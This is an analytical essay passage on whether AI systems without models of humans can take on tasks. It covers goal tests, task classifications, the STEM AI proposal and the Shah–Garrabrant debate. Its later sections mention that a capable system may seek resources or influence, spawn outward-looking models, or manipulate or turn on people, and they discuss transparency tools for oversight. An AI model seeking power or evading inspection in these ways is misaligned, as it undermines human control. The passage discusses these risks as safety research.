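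One of Roitblat's examples is a chessboard with two opposite corners cut off, which leaves 62 squares. The problem is to decide whether 31 dominoes can cover it, if each domino covers two adjacent squares. A program could try one arrangement after another, but counting colours is enough to solve it. Opposite corners have the same colour, so the board has 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Every domino covers one of each, so 31 dominoes can't cover the board. Roitblat says people have to build this change of approach into a program. He thinks current models can repeat such an insight if somebody has published it, but can't solve an insight problem with no known answer.

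Much of the evidence above supports him. People wrote the FrontierMath problems and their answers, and programmers wrote the reports and tests that SWE-bench uses. The models did worse where such preparation didn't cover what people wanted, as with maintainers' unwritten standards.

Roitblat's list is less convincing as an account of who solves a given problem. The number of layers in a network affects everything the model does, but choosing it doesn't help solve any particular theorem. Newell and Simon similarly argued that prepared problems still take real thinking to solve. People gave AlphaEvolve its problems and a way to score the answers, and Wei credits it with several mathematical innovations. Roitblat could reply that guess-and-check isn't insight, since it resembles trying one arrangement of dominoes after another, but the people who set the problems still didn't have the solutions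 beforehand.

Models can also supply some structure themselves. In Li and colleagues' experiment, one model sorted the problems into types, and another turned the pattern of successful reasoning into instructions. People designed the procedure but didn't decide how to approach each dilemma. Similarly, a model given a vague request for a welcoming hall can suggest a bench by the door without a person first turning "welcoming" into a list of requirements, though the client may still dislike the bench.

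The word "only" is therefore too strong. It also makes the claim hard to test, because people have contributed to every AI system, and a defender can always say that the human contribution was the important one. A fairer test would be to give a model an open-ended task, let it choose the criteria, and ask people who didn't help prepare the task to judge the result. If models pass this test, the best remaining argument for Roitblat's side will be that the models learned to structure problems from what people wrote.

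### The contribution of human data

That argument matters for AI systems without models of humans because they couldn't learn from human text how people usually divide up a design or what they tend to object to. The success of a model trained on human text and ratings therefore doesn't show that a system without human models could do the same.

This is clearest for preference models and model judges, which work by imitating human judgment. Without a model of humans, they would have nothing to measure. A rubric could still work if a simple program could check every criterion, as it can check the length of an answer, but few of the criteria people care about can be checked that way.

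Verifiable rewards look more promising, because the checker needs no information about people. But the model that proposes the answers has usually been trained on textbooks, published proofs and other people's code. If its first guesses were much worse, it would rarely produce a right answer to reward. A language model's success in mathematics is therefore evidence about a definite test combined with training on human writing, and it doesn't show how much each contributed.

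Knowledge of people may help a system pass even the tests. A system that understood the diagram tool perfectly could still fail the SWE-bench problem, because it would have to guess that a programmer had named a function `get_annotation`. Correcting the test would remove the need to guess, but a maintainer might still find the system's code hard to read, because readability depends on the reader.

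Researchers could test this by training two systems with the same rewards and the same amount of computing, one starting from a model of human writing and the other from a model trained only on machine-generated formulas and programs. None of the experiments described above makes this comparison. If the second system eventually proved as many theorems, human writing would be helpful but not necessary. If it hardly ever found a first proof to learn from, a definite goal test would not be enough, even in mathematics.

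## Which tasks a system without human models could take on

Even if a system trained only on formulas and programs turned out to be very capable, people would still have to decide which tasks to give it. Checking that a task has a definite goal test is not enough. Picking popular poems, for example, has such a test, but a program can do it well only by modelling readers.

### Five questions about a task

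The following five questions draw on Simon's conditions, Rittel and Webber's ten properties, Wei's conditions for training, and Kumar and Garrabrant's essay, but none of these authors proposed this list.

1. *Can people state the goal test before work starts?* If they will discover some criteria only when they see drafts, somebody has to keep adding to the test.
2. *Can a program or a measurement run the test without anyone's judgment?* A teacher who marks an essay is using judgment, and a model trained to mark like a teacher is imitating it. A technician who reads a number off an instrument is doing neither.
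3. *Do the people entitled to judge the result accept the test?* A clear formula doesn't help much if half the town rejects it.
4. *Can people try out a proposal without irreversible harm?* Any test may turn out to be wrong, and a trial is often how people find out.
5. *How much do the task's data reveal about people?* A system may build a model of humans from its data even if the developers didn't want one.

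| Task | Test stated in advance? | Run without human judgment? | Accepted by those entitled to judge? | Safe to try? | What the data reveal about people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prove a stated theorem | Yes | Yes, by a proof checker | Yes | Yes | Very little |
| Find a faster algorithm | Yes, once people define "faster" | Yes | Usually | Yes, on an isolated computer | Little, unless the test cases come from users |
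| Predict a protein's structure | Yes | Yes, by laboratory measurement | Yes | Yes | Little |
| Write a bus timetable for a fixed objective | Yes | Yes | Not necessarily | Mostly | When and where people travel |
| Design a school curriculum | Only in part | Only for some parts | No | Only in part | How children learn, and what adults want them to learn |
| Choose a freeway route | Only after settling a dispute | Only for costs, times and the like | No | No | Where people live, work and travel |

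Proving a theorem is the clearest example of a task that a system without human models could take on, even though the data contain traces of people. A failed proof wastes only computing time. The data are axioms and earlier proofs, which reflect human choices such as which theorems mathematicians thought worth proving.

Finding a faster algorithm is nearly as suitable, although people have to say what they mean by "faster". Multiplying two complex numbers, *a* + *b*i and *c* + *d*i, normally takes four multiplications: *ac*, *bd*, *ad* and *bc*. A well-known trick uses only three: *ac*, *bd* and (*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*). Subtracting *ac* and *bd* from the third product leaves *ad* + *bc*. A program can confirm by algebra that both methods always give the same answer. But the trick uses three more additions and subtractions, so it is faster only on a machine where multiplying takes much longer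 than adding. Once people have chosen the machine, a program can do the rest of the testing.

Predicting a protein's shape also suits a system without human models. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules, called amino acids, that folds into a particular shape. Biologists can measure the shape, and a prediction is good if it puts the atoms close to their measured positions. A measurement can take months, so developers train systems on proteins whose shapes biologists already know. The work needs people in a laboratory, but their approval doesn't affect whether a prediction is accurate.

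The bus timetable is a mixed case. Suppose a bus leaves a station once an hour, and the objective is to minimize total waiting time. Sixty commuters arrive by train at 8:05, and ten nurses reach the stop at 8:20 after a night shift. If the bus leaves at 8:05, the nurses wait 45 minutes each, or 450 minutes in total. If it leaves at 8:20, the commuters wait 15 minutes each, or 900 in total. The system therefore picks 8:05, but the nurses may ask who chose the objective and why. The operator can change the timetable next month if enough people complain, and a system would learn very little from passenger counts alone about how to persuade a planner. So the system can do the calculation, as long as people remain responsible for the objective.

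The curriculum is a poor candidate on every question. A ministry can test whether pupils have learned long division, but parents, teachers and employers disagree about how much of the week it should get compared with music. A school can run a pilot, but the children in it can't get that time back. Designing a good curriculum also requires knowing what confuses a seven-year-old, and that knowledge is a model of humans. A system without one could still do a small part of the work. If teachers list the topics, the hours each one needs, and which topics depend on others, the system could arrange them so that fractions come before percentages and no week exceeds 25 hours.

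The freeway has the same difficulties, and nobody can undo it once it is built. A system could calculate how much earth builders would have to move for each route or whether a bridge would stand, but people would have to choose between the routes.

None of these verdicts depends on how hard the task is. *Complex Cognition* (2026), a paper on software for exploring data visually, notes that well-structured problems can also be difficult. Factoring the product of two 300-digit primes would do well on all five questions, although it is not yet feasible. A teacher can plan a week of reading lessons in an evening, but nobody has a complete test for whether the lessons are good. Difficulty affects whether a system will succeed, while the five questions are mostly about whether people could tell if it had succeeded and whether they would agree.

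### Other ways to sort tasks

Several recent task classifications also build on Simon or on Rittel and Webber. Most focus more on how much structure a task has than on who judges the result.

Li and colleagues sorted their problems using education researcher David Jonassen's scheme, which has eleven types and places ten of them on a range from well-structured to ill-structured. Theorem proving belongs to a well-structured type called "rule-using", along with searching a database and modifying a recipe. A program can check a proof, but a person has to taste the food to test a modified recipe. Two tasks can therefore have a similar place on the range but differ in whether testing the result requires a person.

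*Toward a Human-AI Task Tensor* (Doshi and Moore, 2025) describes tasks on eight separate scales, including how well defined the task and its output are and how much checking the work needs. It also distinguishes checking the output from checking the process. For example, computer code for an economic model may run without errors even though it makes the wrong assumptions about the market. Another scale covers how a person and an AI system divide the authority to decide. But the paper considers one person working with one system, so this scale doesn't cover a dispute among several people who all claim the right to decide.

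Companies face this question when they choose how much control to give an AI system. In *Do We Have the Knowledge We Need?*, Marx, Maia Avelino and colleagues (2026) base the choice on whether the task is routine, how serious the consequences are, how clear the goals are, and how wide the range of solutions is. They would normally let a system inspect the paint on car parts by itself, because the work is routine, the goal is clear and mistakes are forgivable. They would keep people involved in choosing a site for a new factory, because a mistake there would not be forgivable.

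Both of their examples look different if we consider the people involved. Marx and colleagues call the factory's goal clear and measurable, but people who live beside the site may not accept it, just as the nurse objected to night trains. Marx and colleagues acknowledge that dealing with stakeholders requires a sense of social norms that only people have so far. The paint inspector learns from thousands of annotated examples. If human inspectors made the annotations, the system is learning which flaws inspectors notice, so it contains a very narrow human model, in Kumar and Garrabrant's broad sense of the term.

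Pérez-Ortiz (2026), in *Position*, gives disagreement a larger role. Like the grid of facts and values, her scheme classifies problems by whether people understand the causes and agree on the objectives. Orienting a wind farm's turbines to produce the most energy does well on both. Using cameras to help rangers catch poachers does well only on the first, because the cameras also record local people, and monitoring intended for wildlife can turn into surveillance. A system could detect poachers very accurately and still lose the cooperation of nearby villages.

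*Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making* (2025) adds a condition that the five questions leave out. It argues that automating a task, or using AI to summarize information and make predictions for a doctor, presupposes a stable world as well as a structured task. For example, a program that predicts which patients will need intensive care may pass a definite test on last year's records and then fail when a new virus arrives, because the test measured performance under conditions that no longer hold.

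### Who does the formalizing

On a hopeful reading of Simon, people could turn an ill-structured problem into a well-structured one for the system to solve. But Simon's optimism about AI assumed a system with a very large memory of relevant information. Much of the information relevant to designing a house or a curriculum is about people, so his optimism doesn't automatically extend to a system that must work without it.

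Rittel and Webber would reply that people have already done most of the work by the time the system starts. Suppose a town spends ten months agreeing on what it wants from a new school building and two months designing it. A system that could design the building instantly would shorten the project from twelve months to ten, or by about 17 per cent. *What Understanding Means in AI-Laden Astronomy* (2026) similarly argues that much of the difficulty in research is working out which problems are worth solving and how to frame them.

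This reply probably underestimates the solver, because people often discover what they want by looking at drafts. If each draft takes two minutes instead of two months, residents can look at fifty while they are still arguing about what to build. Someone may notice from the third draft that parents have nowhere to wait out of the rain. The solver has helped people formalize the problem without knowing anything about parents. It still can't help them decide whether a shelter for parents matters more than a larger library.

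### Four difficulties that Kumar and Garrabrant accept

Kumar and Garrabrant don't pretend that doing without human models would be easy. *Thoughts on Human Models* describes four difficulties.

The most basic concern is usefulness. If people had a system that could only prove theorems or build objects atom by atom, it isn't obvious how they would use it to bring about a better future. Neither giving everyone access nor limiting it to a few people would guarantee a better future. A drug company might use the system to make a vaccine, and an army might use it to make a weapon.

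A system may also acquire human models by accident. Kumar and Garrabrant point out that even abstract puzzles contain information about the people who designed them, especially if the puzzles represent practical human problems. Suppose a system trains on thousands of unlabeled scheduling puzzles, and nearly all of them have a long gap every 24 hours and a short one midway between the long gaps. By learning this pattern, the system learns something about when people sleep and eat lunch.

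Explicit specifications also usually leave out something people care about. Suppose a programmer asks for a sorting program and a proof that its output is always in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, since an empty list has nothing out of order. The programmer forgot to require that the output contain the same items as the input. That condition is easy to add, but a specification for a transit system needs many more conditions, so it is easier to miss one. This is why developers want machines to work out what people mean, and Kumar and Garrabrant found it hard to see how a machine could do that without modelling people.

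Modelling humans may improve a system's performance even on clearly specified tasks. Some tasks may need abilities that developers could most easily get by copying human thinking, and the copied parts may carry information about human preferences that is hard to remove. Developers who use human models could then outcompete those who avoid them.

Kumar and Garrabrant say their arguments aren't meant to be decisive. They recommend deciding early in a design whether to use human models, because these should be done very well if they are a good idea and left out entirely otherwise. This advice is easy to follow for theorems but harder for the bus timetable, which needs a little information about people.

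### STEM AI

One way to make a system without human models useful is to look for fields where tasks that don't involve people are already valuable. *STEM AI*, a 2020 proposal, would train a model only on abstract problems in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Developers would use *transparency tools*, which inspect what a model is computing, to make sure it wasn't reasoning about anything else.

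Such a system couldn't write an email or run a company. But a cure for a major disease would be worth a great deal even if the system that found it could do nothing outside biology. Protein folding and nanotechnology are the proposal's examples of problems that would bring very large economic benefits if solved.

Restricting the subject matter doesn't by itself make the system safe. A very capable system may pursue resources or influence because they help with almost any goal, including solving physics problems. A model that considers only its own problems might also create another model that considers the outside world. Developers would still need to prevent or limit such behaviour, though according to the proposal this may be easier in a system that doesn't model people.

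The proposal has another weakness if people hope to use their first powerful AI system to make the next one safe. Making an AI system do what people intend requires some understanding of people, which a STEM system lacks by design. Such a system could therefore speed up the development of powerful technology without making later AI systems any safer.

### Shah's objections and Garrabrant's answers

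*Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021) is an edited transcript of a conversation about AI systems without human models between Garrabrant and Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind. Garrabrant argued that it might be possible to build a system that only solves physics problems, that this might be safer than the alternatives, and that such a system might be enough to "save the world". He did not think it likely that all three claims were true, but he thought the chance was high enough to deserve a lot of attention. Shah was somewhat more pessimistic about each claim.

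Shah's most general objection is that avoiding human models loses information needed to pick out the few behaviors people want. One *bit* of information rules out half the possibilities, so if a system could behave in 1,024 ways and people want exactly one, it needs ten bits to find it. Suppose general rules, such as not breaking things, supply six bits. That leaves 1,024 / 2⁶ = 16 ways to behave, and the system can't choose between them. Four more bits would be enough, but a system that had them would also understand people better. Shah concludes that the most useful systems will be those that know most about what people want, and that developers will find it hard to hold back from building them.

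This argument is much stronger for some tasks than for others. For the curriculum, nearly all the missing information concerns children and the adults who teach them. The formal statement of a theorem and the rules of logic already determine what counts as an answer, so a system that knows nothing about people is missing little of this kind of information.

His other objection is that oversight would be lost. People can judge a system only by its results, or they can also inspect and correct its reasoning. Shah expects correcting the reasoning to make systems much safer, but a system would learn about people from the corrections. He began the conversation by saying that the amount of human modelling depends mainly on the task, and Garrabrant persuaded him that this kind of feedback matters too. Shah guessed that the feedback might multiply a physics system's information about humans by ten,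 a number he said he had made up. For a sales or marketing system, he thought it might add 1 per cent, because the task already involves so much information about people. A developer who wants to exclude human models from a physics system would therefore have to give up a valuable form of supervision.

Garrabrant answered that excluding human models makes a different form of supervision easier. With good transparency tools, an inspector might be able to tell whether a system is reasoning about physics or about people. If the system is allowed to reason about people, the inspector has to tell whether it is trying to help or manipulate them, which is much harder. By 2021, Garrabrant considered this the strongest reason to avoid human models, although the 2019 essay didn't include it.

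Garrabrant also granted that a system that doesn't learn from people how to reason has to discover this through a long search, and may end up reasoning in a way that nobody understands. He argued that this risk was different enough from manipulation for researchers to study both, and that they had neglected systems without human models. He didn't claim that opaque reasoning was less dangerous than manipulation.

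Shah accepted part of this. He thought a STEM system somewhat more capable than people might well be safer, because it couldn't successfully turn on people without understanding them. But a far more capable one might seek more resources, start learning about the outside world, and quickly find out about people. Garrabrant replied that he didn't want to rely on such systems forever. He suggested that they might, for example, help to develop brain-scanning technology, which people could then use to build AI more safely. Shah still thought a plan based on human feedback was more than a hundred times as likely to work, though he favoured steering AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing.

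Much of the disagreement in Bensinger's transcript is about what inspectors will be able to see inside a system. Garrabrant's plan requires tools that can detect any reasoning about people. The alternative requires tools that can specifically detect manipulation, and Shah was more hopeful than Garrabrant that researchers could develop them. Garrabrant also worried that a system might need to reason about agents, meaning things that pursue goals, to do anything very powerful. If so, a physics system might learn a good deal that applies to people without encountering any, and it would be much harder to draw his line between reasoning about people and other reasoning.

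### Where the goal test misleads

A system without human models can't safely and usefully take on every task with a goal test. A social media company can measure a feed of posts very precisely by counting clicks, shares and time spent reading, but a system can do well on that measure only by learning how people react. Pérez-Ortiz cites an audit of Twitter, now X, which found that ranking posts by engagement amplified emotional content and hostility towards other groups, and that users didn't prefer the political posts the ranking selected for them.

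A test that measures only a machine can also mislead, because people respond to what the machine does. Pérez-Ortiz reports an estimate that self-driving technology reduces a car's operating emissions by an average of 21 per cent through better fuel economy. Engineers could measure this without knowing anything about the passengers. But people may travel more when they don't have to drive, and estimates of the increase in household mileage range from 2 to 47 per cent. An increase of about 27 per cent would cancel the saving, because 0.79 × 1.27 is about 1. Predicting whether the technology would reduce emissions from driving therefore requires a forecast of human behaviour, which a system without human models couldn't make.

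A result can pass a good test and still be unsafe. Some widely used encryption relies on nobody being able to factor very large numbers. A system that found a fast way to factor them would have solved a well-structured problem without needing to know that people exist. Whoever controlled the system could then read messages that other people had encrypted this way.

The assumption also excludes too much, since a system without human models can be useful for tasks that have no goal test, as long as people do the judging. Astronomers can't write down in advance everything that would make a discovery interesting. But a program could search a million telescope images for objects that match nothing in the catalogue, and give the hundred strangest to an astronomer. The program needs a measure of strangeness, which is a goal test for its search but not for the astronomer's part of the work. The astronomer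 still has to judge which of the hundred are interesting, and many may be dust or camera faults.

This arrangement works best if the program isn't trained on the astronomer's ratings. A program trained on them would probably choose objects the astronomer finds more interesting, but that interest would then be weaker evidence that the program had found anything new.
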